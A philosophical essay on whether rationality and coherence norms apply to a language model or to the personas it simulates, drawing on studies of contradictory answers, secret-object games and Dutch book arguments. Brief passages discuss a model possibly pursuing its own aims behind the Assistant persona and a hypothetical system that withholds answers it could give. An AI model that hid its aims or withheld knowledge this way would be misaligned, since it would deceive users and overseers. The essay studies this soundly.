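# Whether rationality norms apply to a language model or to the personas it simulates

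## Coherence norms, language models and personas

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and their answers sometimes contradict one another. Philosophers have long held that a rational thinker's beliefs should fit together, and they call requirements of this kind coherence norms. The simplest forbids believing both a statement and its denial. Researchers now test language models against these norms and report how often the models break them. Such reports make sense only if something holds the beliefs, and it is unclear what does, because one model can write in the voice of many different characters.

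In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, asking each question in a fresh conversation. One question asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and another asked whether it opposed the same course. A respondent with a settled view should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, nearly always answered "no" to both. Taken at face value, the model rejected the claim that the action is right when asked if it approved, and accepted that claim when asked if it opposed the action.

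Concluding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is incoherent requires assuming that each answer expresses a belief and that both beliefs belong to one believer (the entity that holds a belief, conscious or not). The second assumption is needed because when two jurors give opposite answers, neither has broken a coherence norm.

Huang's own data cast doubt on the assumption that each answer expresses a belief. Huang also had the models rate every course of action and its alternative on numerical scales, varying the wording and the scale, and each model's ratings showed a fairly steady position on each dilemma. Further variations showed that Sonnet 4.5 contradicted itself mostly because of a bias towards the word "no", along with a smaller bias towards the option printed last. It had no detectable preference for rejecting things. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) describes a similar gap across languages,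 where a model's yes-or-no answer can change while its judgment stays the same. Contradictory answers are therefore weaker evidence of contradictory beliefs than they seem.

Some contradictions presumably remain after this kind of check. The assumption that they belong to a single believer then needs its own defence, which depends on how a language model comes to give different answers.

### How one model gives different answers

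Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, $p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$. To produce text, a program samples (randomly draws) one token from this distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature $T$, the program in effect raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

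Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. At temperature 1, it will say "no" in about three conversations out of ten. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces that share to about 1.4%, and the share approaches zero as the temperature does, even though the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same.

How much this matters in practice varies by model. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models predicted each survey respondent's answers ten times at temperature 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash almost never changed their predictions, with agreement of about 0.97 or higher on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-5.4-mini reached only 0.60 on one of the two survey questions.

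The text before a question also changes the probabilities, even when it has no bearing on the answer. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put irrelevant sentences before test questions, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They found that answers that shifted less were more likely to be correct. They treat a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, rather than as one coherent view.

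Other changes of context are more systematic, because they change who seems to be talking. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gave a GPT-3 model a short story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf together in a vacuum chamber. When the story describes Pat as a physicist, Pat predicts that both will fall at the same rate. When it says Pat has never seen the demonstration, Pat predicts that the bowling ball will land first, and the model's text then corrects the mistake. The same weights produced opposite predictions about physics, but few people would call that a contradiction, because the predictions belong to different characters.

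A persona is a character with recognisable beliefs, values and traits that a model can speak as. Prompting a model into a persona means supplying text that the character's words are likely to follow. The prompt may describe the character or just imitate the character's style.

Models acquire this ability in pre-training, when they learn only to predict the next token of books, web pages, code and forum threads. A model with only this training is called a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting such text well requires some model of the people who appear in it and the people who wrote it. Developers can turn a base model into a crude chatbot by giving it a transcript in which a character labelled "Assistant" helps a user, and letting it write the next reply.

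In post-training, developers go further and adjust the model's weights, for example by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. The resulting post-trained model has a default persona in conversations with users, called the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training refines this one character, which the model builds from the repertoire it learned in pre-training. They are unsure how complete this account is.

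Differences in persona do not explain every contradiction between conversations. Huang did not instruct the Claude models to play a character, so the simplest reading is that the Assistant gave both of Sonnet 4.5's answers. The fact that the conversations were separate is not enough to show that two characters gave them.

### Three norms, and what counts as breaking them

The norm of logical consistency forbids holding beliefs that cannot all be true. A believer violates it by believing both that a bridge is 90 metres long and that it is more than 100 metres long.

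A credence is the strength of a belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Probabilism is the norm that a believer's credences should obey the axioms of probability. No credence may fall below 0, a certain truth gets 1, and when two possibilities exclude each other, the credence that one or the other holds equals the sum of the credences in each. A credence in $p$ and a credence in not-$p$ must therefore add up to 1, so a believer with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.5 in no rain violates probabilism. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses the same two numbers to show how such a believer can lose money by betting. The believer will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it does not. Together the tickets cost 1.10 and pay exactly 1, so the believer loses 0.10 whether or not it rains.

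A credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France is a very firm belief that Paris is in France. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from the belief that there is a 99% chance of Paris being in France. A credence also differs from a next-token probability, but the paper proposes a way to calculate credences from next-token probabilities. To find the model's credence in $p$, it adds up the model's probabilities for every way of saying yes to the question whether $p$ is the case, then divides by the total for every way of saying yes or no. If affirmative replies get 0.6, negative replies 0.2 and evasions the rest, the credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Other researchers ask the model to state its credence as a number.

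The 0.75 might be one uncertain believer's confidence in $p$, or it might equally come from a model that answers three-quarters of the time as a character who is sure of $p$ and otherwise as a character who is sure that $p$ is false.

Conditionalization is the norm that credences should change on new evidence as Bayes' theorem says. On learning evidence $E$, the new credence in a hypothesis $H$ should be

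$$cr_{\text{new}}(H) = \frac{cr(E \mid H)\,cr(H)}{cr(E \mid H)\,cr(H) + cr(E \mid \neg H)\,cr(\neg H)}.$$

Suppose a believer assigns a hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and thinks the evidence has probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. On learning the evidence, the believer should raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.8. Raising it only to 0.6 violates conditionalization.

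Logical consistency and probabilism govern beliefs held at one time, while conditionalization governs how beliefs change. A person who answers "yes" to a question on Monday and "no" on Tuesday may be rational if they received new evidence in between. For language models, the time between answers is a poor guide to which kind of norm applies. Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so two conversations a day apart can start from the same state. Within one conversation, text accumulates, and some of it may be evidence.

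Researchers disagree about whether text in a conversation counts as the model's evidence. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that current models have evidence in the required sense, since they lack anything like perception, and conclude that conditionalization does not yet apply to them. Filbry and colleagues put experimental results into the conversation and compare the model's updated credences with those given by Bayes' theorem. That procedure seems reasonable if the believer exists within a conversation, but it is harder to justify if the believer is the set of weights, which the conversation does not change.

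Incoherence also differs from inaccuracy. Suppose one forecaster has credence 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain, another has 0.2 and 0.9, and the day stays dry. The second forecaster is incoherent, because the credences sum to 1.1, but is much more accurate than the first, who is coherent. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, adds up the squared distances between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), and lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 1.62 and the second 0.05. A model's error rate on a factual quiz therefore does not measure its coherence, and coherence can be tested without an answer key.

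Hofweber and colleagues call something arational if norms of rationality do not apply to it, as with a toaster, and irrational if the norms apply and it violates them, as with a person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not. They class base models as generally arational and argue that training for truthfulness can make the norms apply to a model.

### Belief in a thin sense

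Many people doubt that language models believe anything. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. We can ask whether rationality norms apply without settling that dispute. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers defines a weaker notion, quasi-belief. A system quasi-believes that $p$ if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes $p$. Interpretivists hold that real belief is nothing more than this. Chalmers only stipulates the term and takes no position on whether they are right.

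The standard is low. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers as allowing that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map meets it, since the robot's behaviour fits a belief about the layout of the apartment.

An experiment can show that a language model does not behave as if it had a stable belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of a model's answers on a case, they inferred a single number, which they treated as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. The predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did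 much worse for weaker ones.

Congdon thinks quasi-beliefs are too fragile to be of much use, because a prompt that steers the model into playing a villain inverts them instantly. That complaint is fair if the villain and the Assistant are the same believer, but if they are two believers, the prompt has changed which one is speaking without inverting either one's beliefs. The thin notion of quasi-belief doesn't settle whether they are one believer or two. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) observe in *Where is the Mind?* that even someone who regards talk of a model's mental states as a useful fiction has to say which entity the fiction is about.

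### The question in its exact form

What a coherence test shows depends on who or what is taken to hold the beliefs. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as whether a film would reach a certain review score. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the answers violated probability theory in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and type of violation. When all the questions were asked in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4. Inconsistencies between conversations count as incoherence if the model is the believer, but if each conversation has its own believer, only inconsistencies within a conversation do. The drop is not evidence for personas in particular, because a model that can read its earlier answers can also make its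 later ones consistent with them.

Suppose a language model gives several answers, in one conversation or in many. Suppose also that each answer expresses a belief or a credence in the thin sense, and that no coherent believer could hold them all at once. Is there a single entity that holds them all at once and to which coherence norms apply, and if so, which entity is it?

Coherence norms might apply to the model, meaning the trained network, whichever character it voices. Hofweber and colleagues apply them this way to models trained for truthfulness. The norms might instead apply to the persona. Marks and colleagues consider it potentially "fraught" to attribute beliefs to a language model but sensible to attribute them to a character in the text it writes. Andreas had earlier made the stronger claim that when a model has learned from authors who disagree, beliefs exist only for the particular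 agents it is modelling in a given context.

The remaining answer is that the norms apply to neither the model nor its personas. Some people who hold this view think there is no believer at all, while others look for one elsewhere. Chalmers ties the quasi-believer to the thread of memory that runs through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance, which is one model running through one conversation, whatever hardware does the computing. They still regard two persona-based views as serious rivals.

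## The argument that a model's contradictions come from many simulated authors

Andreas used an invented encyclopedia to test the idea that a model's contradictions come from different authors. The encyclopedia was simple enough that he knew which type of author wrote each article. It was built from propositions such as "cats are mammals" and "elephants are not small". A-type authors believed one set of propositions, and B-type authors believed another. O-type authors believed everything in both sets, even where the sets contradicted each other. Each type made up a third of the contributors. Each article had a single author, who listed ten propositions they believed.

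Andreas generated 10,000 articles this way and trained a small language model on them. The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far, in this case a list of 512 numbers. The articles had no labels showing whether they came from A, B or O.

When Andreas had the trained network write articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% mixed propositions in a way that only an O-type author would. By contrast, if the A and B sets had no propositions in common, a network that had learned only how common each proposition is would have drawn half its propositions from the A set and written a pure A-type article only about once in a thousand attempts.

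Andreas also trained a simple classifier to identify an author's type from the network's running summary at an article's fifth token. It was right 98% of the time on articles it had not seen before. When he set the network's starting summary to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time. The information about authorship in the summary therefore affected what the network wrote.

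The network's articles constantly contradict one another, and Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate. On this basis, he claims that only the agents a model simulates have beliefs. Because the people who wrote the training text disagree with one another, he sees no reason to expect the whole model to encode a belief about any proposition.

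The word "any" is too strong. Suppose "cats are mammals" belongs to both the A set and the B set. Every author will then assert it, and so will the network, whichever author it imitates. One can still deny that the network believes it, but not on the grounds that the authors disagree, because they agree on this point.

### The argument step by step

Andreas does not lay out his reasoning as a list, but applied to contradictions it comes to something like this:

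1. The text that a language model learns from has many authors, and their beliefs conflict.
2. Predicting such text well requires inferring what kind of author produced the text so far.
3. When the model continues a text or answers a question, its output expresses the beliefs of the author it has inferred.
4. Two samples can therefore express the beliefs of two different authors, and a conflict between them is not one reasoner's failure.

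Hardly anyone disputes that the people who write a model's training text disagree with each other. In product reviews, for example, buyers contradict each other about the same product, while each review is mostly consistent with itself. Reviews also provide some evidence that models infer something about the author from real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

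Whether a person is pleased or displeased is much simpler to infer than their whole outlook, though, and Andreas grants that real models infer authors less cleanly than the encyclopedia network did. Models are trained without labels for who wrote each text or what the writer believed, and learning without such labels often produces wrong answers. Some training text also comes from automated processes and has no author with beliefs. It is therefore too strong to say that prediction "requires" inferring the author, though doing so helps and models do it to some extent.

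Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong, support the claim that a model's answers express the inferred author's beliefs. Andreas reports that with an ordinary prompt, models answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58%, and with a prompt full of conspiracy theories it fell below 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so many of the answers must have depended on who seemed to be giving them. But models given the Professor Smith prompt still got 42% of the questions wrong, and a careful professor would be unlikely to hold all of those mistaken beliefs. At least some of the errors presumably reflect gaps in the model's knowledge that changing the author would not fill.

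The final step also requires that the author changed between the two samples. In the encyclopedia experiment, each article started from nothing, so the network could simulate a new author every time. A change of author is much less likely between two conversations that open with the same description of a helpful assistant. Anyone who excuses a contradiction this way needs some evidence that the author changed. For example, other answers might have changed along with the disputed one, since an A-type article differs from a B-type article in many propositions at once.

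Simulating many authors does not excuse a model's contradictions within one document. Andreas opens his paper with an example in which a GPT-3 model was given the line "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died". The model repeated the line and then explained that the mother had always made grilled cheese for the narrator in childhood. The contradiction occurs in one short paragraph with one narrator, and Andreas treats such passages as failures to write like any author with coherent beliefs.

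O-type authors complicate this because they are incoherent. When the encyclopedia network writes an article that asserts a proposition and its denial, it may be imitating an O-type author perfectly, in which case its prediction is good and the incoherence is the author's. A contradictory document can be an accurate imitation of an incoherent author or a poor imitation of a coherent one, and it may not be possible to tell which from the text alone. The grilled cheese passage looks like a poor imitation, since few incoherent authors would write it. Still, the many-authors argument does not show that everything a model simulates is coherent.

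### From authors to characters

The same reasoning extends from authors to characters of every kind. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed an idea that had circulated online since 2022. They call the language model, together with the program that samples from it, a simulator, and the characters in its text simulacra. The simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, but a simulacrum can appear to have them to the extent that the model plays the character convincingly.

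Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and the model now names France as world champions. On this view, the model has no false belief about football, because it is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person, and such a person would have said France in 2018.

Shanahan and colleagues also suggest generating the last reply in a conversation many times to distinguish a model that is playing an honest but misinformed character from one that is making things up. The first will give much the same answer each time, while the second will give answers that vary widely in meaning. When answers to the same prompt vary this much, the most likely explanation is often that no character had a settled belief on the matter. In that case, the answers don't express an author's beliefs, and there are no conflicting beliefs to explain.

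Shanahan and colleagues think the comparison with an actor is imperfect because an actor studies a part in advance. At the start of a conversation with a model, many characters are compatible with the text so far. Each new sentence rules some of them out, but the model never has to settle on exactly one. They call this range of possible characters, each with its own probability, a superposition of simulacra.

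### The secret object in twenty questions

Their illustration is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person in the first role picks an object and remembers it, but a chatbot told to "think of an object" and keep it secret need not pick anything. It can answer each question in a way that fits its earlier answers, and each answer narrows the range of objects that still fit.

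Suppose the answers so far establish that the object is alive, lives on land and is bigger than a person. If the player gives up and asks what it was, the model might put a probability of 0.6 on "elephant", 0.3 on "giraffe" and 0.1 on "horse". The program draws one, say "elephant". If the player has the program generate that reply again, it may be "giraffe", which fits the earlier answers equally well. A person who had been thinking of an elephant would have named it both times. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a version of the game for students, compares this with the "surprise version" described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler. In that version, the players agree on no object beforehand and require only that some object fit all the answers.

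"Elephant" and "giraffe" are incompatible reports about a single earlier choice, but they don't reveal two conflicting beliefs, because the model never made a choice that it could have beliefs about. Shanahan and colleagues say that the model never commits to a single role either, just as it never commits to an object.

The game is a poor analogy for questions on which a model's training text strongly favours one answer. Nothing in training favours the elephant in this particular game, so its absence from the model's state is unsurprising, whereas training does favour "Paris" over "Lyon" as the capital of France in any conversation. The lack of a secret object therefore tells us little about whether the model has stable beliefs on such questions.

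Several teams have since tested whether models can hold a hidden choice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave a model ten numbers or ten objects and told it to choose one secretly. After each question and answer, they asked in a separate copy of the conversation which item the model had chosen. The reported choice changed at least once in 94 to 100% of the dialogues, depending on the model and the task. They concluded that the model's internal belief about its target was drifting.

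A simpler explanation is that the model had no target to drift away from. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open-weight models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". A model's internal state depends only on its weights and the tokens it has processed. For each model, every game was therefore in the same state after "DONE", whether the model would later report option 3 or option 7. The later answers were spread across all ten options. When Shkolnikov wrote the secret choice into the model's context, the model put about 99.9% of its probability on that option, and the drift almost disappeared.

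Shkolnikov's argument seems stronger to me. A model could still lean towards the same option in every game, as many people lean towards 7, but that would be a standing preference and not a choice made in one game. The drift that Luo and colleagues measured probably occurred because the growing conversation changed the model's responses to a question that never had an answer.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that no chatbot whose replies depend only on the visible conversation can both leave more than one secret possible and guarantee replies faithful to a secret fixed at the start. Suppose two secret words fit the conversation so far, but the correct reply to the player's next guess depends on which word is the real one. The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the chatbot gives each possible reply with the same probability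 and cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly for both words.

They then ran two games with four open-weight models. In one, the model hosted Hangman. In the other, it played a patient with a hidden illness, and the player asked about symptoms. After four turns, they split the conversation into several copies. In one copy they asked for the secret, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate that fitted the evidence. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and no other candidate.

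| What the model could keep between turns | Passed, Hangman | Passed, illness game |
|---|---|---|
| Only the visible conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| All of its hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Short private notes, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The ranges cover the four models. Having a private place to write down the secret made most of the difference, although Qwen3 32B did poorly in the illness game throughout. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that many chat services discard a model's hidden reasoning after each turn, while some newer ones keep it. Whether a chatbot can have a secret object therefore depends partly on the software around the model.

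A model without a secret can still answer consistently. Kocakir and Ugurdag studied a game in which the player guesses a five-digit number, and the host replies with how many digits are correct and in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. They simulated a host that has no number. For each guess, it randomly picks a number that fits all its earlier replies and scores the guess against that number. This host never contradicts itself, and players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against a host with a real number. Shanahan and colleagues describe this kind of host.

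Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games with ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. In every game, ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number, but somewhere between the fourth and seventh turns, its replies became impossible for any number to satisfy. In one game, only 73685 fit its first six replies, but when the player guessed 73685, ChatGPT replied that two digits were right. In four games, the number it named at the end contradicted most of its replies, and in the fifth it claimed to have forgotten the number. Five games on one account are a small sample, but ChatGPT clearly contradicted itself, and not having a secret number does not excuse this. The contradictions arose within one conversation and in the voice of one character.

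Within a single reply, a model can settle on an answer slightly before giving it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tracked the probabilities a model gave to each possible final answer as it worked through a problem, and found that the eventual answer stabilised before it appeared in the text, even when it was wrong. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave models two conflicting documents and predicted almost perfectly from their internal activity which one they would follow. In the Qwen model it studied, that signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt than when the answer was forming. Neither study shows a commitment that lasts from one turn to the next without leaving any trace in the text.

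### One default character

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and were unsure how far their account holds after post-training. Marks and colleagues address this uncertainty with their persona selection model. They claim that a model learns a repertoire of characters in pre-training, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then mainly interact with.

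If that is right, the many-authors argument is much weaker for chatbots. The encyclopedia network could simulate three kinds of author, all equally likely. In an ordinary conversation, a post-trained model strongly defaults to the Assistant, so most contradictions between conversations are probably the Assistant's own, like those in Huang's test. However, Marks and colleagues discuss a view on which each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. On this view, the model ends up with several hypotheses about the character, and different conversations may bring out different ones. They think the strict form of this view is too strong for the evidence.

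Under the persona selection model, the language model is like the author of a story and the Assistant is like a character in it. Suppose a character states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the correct temperature. The author might also have written the sentence for a purpose unrelated to portraying the character, such as passing a coded message to readers. Only this last kind of explanation would count against the persona selection model.

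Marks and colleagues use the comparison to explain contradictions within one reply. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its hidden reasoning, then opened its visible reply with "No", called the sum incorrect, and corrected itself. People rarely behave like this. They suggest that the model predicts that the Assistant will say "no" to such simple questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions, but also that the Assistant will be knowledgeable. The model then fails to combine these predictions, like an actor with contradictory stage directions.

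That may well be what happened, and it resembles the bias towards "no" that Huang found in Sonnet 4.5. This explanation also makes the theory hard to refute, because one could describe almost any strange output as a clumsy attempt to portray the Assistant. If the account is correct, the contradiction in Haiku's reply is a fault in the model's portrayal and does not straightforwardly show that the Assistant has contradictory beliefs.

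Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour in a chatbot. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, the model is an alien agent, which people in the field often draw as a tentacled monster called a shoggoth, and it uses the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes. In between, the model has a simple mechanism that selects which character speaks.

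One of their examples shows how such a mechanism would matter for coherence. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model can voice Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It might learn to speak as Alice until the Olympics come up and then as Bob. Neither character lies, and each could be perfectly coherent, but a defence based only on the characters would overlook that the system as a whole reliably withholds answers it has the information to give.

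The evidence on whether anything lies outside the Assistant is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without conversation formatting, it treated them as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. A base model might have done the same, and nothing in this behavior suggests an agent with its own agenda.

But they also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user said they would give it a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model consistently favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the base model it came from typically chose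 that result about 50% of the time.

Sonnet 4.5's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The model itself may have acquired those preferences, the Assistant's traits may leak into the other characters the model voices, or the model may have learned to expect stories to go the way the Assistant would like. These explanations attribute the preferences to different things, and the coin test can't distinguish between them. Each would count against the view that a post-trained model is still a neutral predictor of what people write.

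### Playing a role or modelling itself

Some people reject the idea that a model plays the Assistant. The essay *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* discusses a Twitter exchange between David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey. Chalmers had written that "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". To realise a character is, roughly, to be the system whose workings make that character exist. Lindsey responded by asking what the model is doing when it completes a transcript in which John F. Kennedy says he was born in 1917. It seems odd to say that the model realises Kennedy, and there is a good deal of evidence that models treat the Assistant much like their other characters.

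*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* locates the difference in how well each character fits the model's actual situation. A model that took itself to be Kennedy would soon find that it could not sign a cheque or walk across a room, and that it was fluent in dozens of programming languages. A model that takes itself to be an AI assistant will find the users, files and Python interpreter it expects. The Assistant is thus a fairly accurate description of the system producing the text.

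Developers can still stipulate parts of that description. For example, there was no fact about what the model was called before Anthropic chose the name Claude. But pre-training data also includes a great deal about language models, and in later training models act, for instance by running code, and get results back. The essay's author expects this evidence to make a model's picture of itself more accurate, and predicts that it would be hard to train a model on large amounts of coding and end up with one that takes itself to be a president in the 1960s, though nobody seems to have tried.

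Current models give some grounds for doubting the self-modelling view. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that was running a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Such mistakes are easier to explain if the system builds the Assistant out of human characters than if its main source is evidence about itself. The self-modelling view allows for an imperfect self-model, but it predicts that these mistakes should become rarer as models gain more experience of acting in the world.

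One reader replied that the essay confuses the model with its characters. A model might accurately represent that it is a language model, that it can voice many characters and that its developers have trained it towards one of them. It could still voice a Kennedy who is wrong about his own situation.

I think the reply is right that an accurate self-description does not by itself make the Assistant's beliefs the model's beliefs. But the self-modelling view still weakens the many-authors defence for chatbots. If the Assistant is how the model represents itself, two contradictory answers from the Assistant are harder to explain as lines written for a character. How much harder probably depends on the subject. Running code can teach a model that it has no body, but it does little to settle what the model should think about a moral dilemma. The feedback that is supposed to keep a self-model consistent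 is weakest on the questions where the writers in the model's training data disagreed.

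## When conflicting beliefs belong to one believer

To blame one reasoner for two contradictory answers, we need a way to tell when two beliefs belong to the same believer. Philosophers have asked how to do this for whole people, parts of people and groups. The standard argument for probabilism is a good place to start because it assumes an answer.

### Bets that guarantee a loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, like the two tickets sold to the believer with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. The Dutch book argument applies the same reasoning to every violation of the probability axioms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* presents it, the argument starts by treating credences as fair prices for bets. A theorem then shows that if a believer's credences break the axioms, a bookmaker can find bets that each look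 fair to the believer but together guarantee a loss. Being open to a guaranteed loss is a defect, so credences ought to obey the axioms.

If credences in rain and no rain add up to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead of selling them. Someone with credences of 0.4 and 0.5 would sell the pair for 90 cents and then owe a dollar whether or not it rained. A further theorem shows that no bookmaker can guarantee a loss for a believer who obeys the axioms. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti called credences that are safe from Dutch books "coherent," according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

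Few people meet such a bookmaker, and a believer who saw the trap could refuse the second ticket. Many defenders of the argument reply that the lost money is only a symptom of a fault in the believer's opinions. A believer who would pay $1.10 for the pair of tickets values a guaranteed dollar at more than a dollar, which is a mistake even if nobody offers a bet.

In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), David Christensen points out that two people's bets can guarantee them a joint loss without either person being irrational. Suppose Ana has credence 0.7 in rain and Ben has credence 0.7 in no rain, and each obeys the probability axioms. A bookmaker sells Ana a 70-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and sells Ben a 70-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry. Whatever the weather, one of them gains 30 cents and the other loses 70, so together they lose 40 cents.

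Their loss is exactly the size of their disagreement. If one person has credence $a$ in rain and another has a lower credence $b$, then on one-dollar bets they jointly lose

$$a + (1 - b) - 1 = a - b.$$

A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from any two people whose credences differ. If a guaranteed joint loss were enough to show irrationality, no two rational people could disagree.

Neither Ana nor Ben would pay too much for the pair of tickets, which is certain to return one dollar. Ana would pay 70 cents for the rain ticket and 30 cents for the other, and Ben's prices also add up to a dollar. The bookmaker can collect $1.40 only by selling one ticket to Ana and the other to Ben. This would still be true if they were married and shared a bank account. They would then have good reason to agree on the household's bets, but they could do so without changing their minds about the weather.

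A guaranteed loss from a Dutch book counts against a set of credences only if we already know that they belong to one believer. We therefore can't use a Dutch book to find out how many believers there are.

### The same person at different times

Bookmakers can also exploit someone who breaks conditionalization, by offering bets on different days. Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) gives figures that would fit a medical test. Before the test, a patient has credence 0.5 that the result will be positive, and credence 0.75 that she is ill if it is positive. Once she sees a positive result, conditionalization requires her credence that she is ill to be 0.75, but it will be only 0.65. A bookmaker who knows this offers her three bets, each of which looks fair to her at the time. The table gives her winnings in dollars.

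| Bet | Negative result | Positive result, ill | Positive result, not ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test, on being ill (void if the result is negative) | 0 | +25 | −75 |
| Before the test, on a positive result | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| After a positive result, against being ill | no bet | −35 | +65 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Hedden denies that this makes the patient irrational. Like Ana and Ben, the patient before the test and the patient after it have different opinions, and a bookmaker profits from the difference. He compares them to the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, and both end up worse off than if neither had, but neither need be irrational. Calling the patient irrational assumes that she must agree with her earlier self in a way that two people need not agree, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Christensen also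 criticized arguments of this kind.

Hedden concludes that, for purposes of rationality, two stages of one person's life are related much as two people are. What someone ought to believe now depends on their present state of mind, and their earlier beliefs matter only if they affect that state.

One of Hedden's arguments uses a case in which a machine scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body, and builds one exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original traveller. Hedden thinks we can say what the Los Angeles copy ought to believe without settling that dispute, because what she ought to believe depends only on her present evidence. Conditionalization makes it depend on whether she is the original traveller, because the rule ties a person's new credences to that same person's old ones.

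He also discusses a story about false memories. A coin toss decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she comes by sea, her memories of the trip are replaced on arrival with false memories of the mountains. A traveller who comes by the mountains can be certain of her route while she is on it. Once she arrives, her credence that she came by the mountains should fall to 0.5, because she would remember mountains either way. But she has learned nothing new about her route, so if she followed conditionalization she would remain certain.

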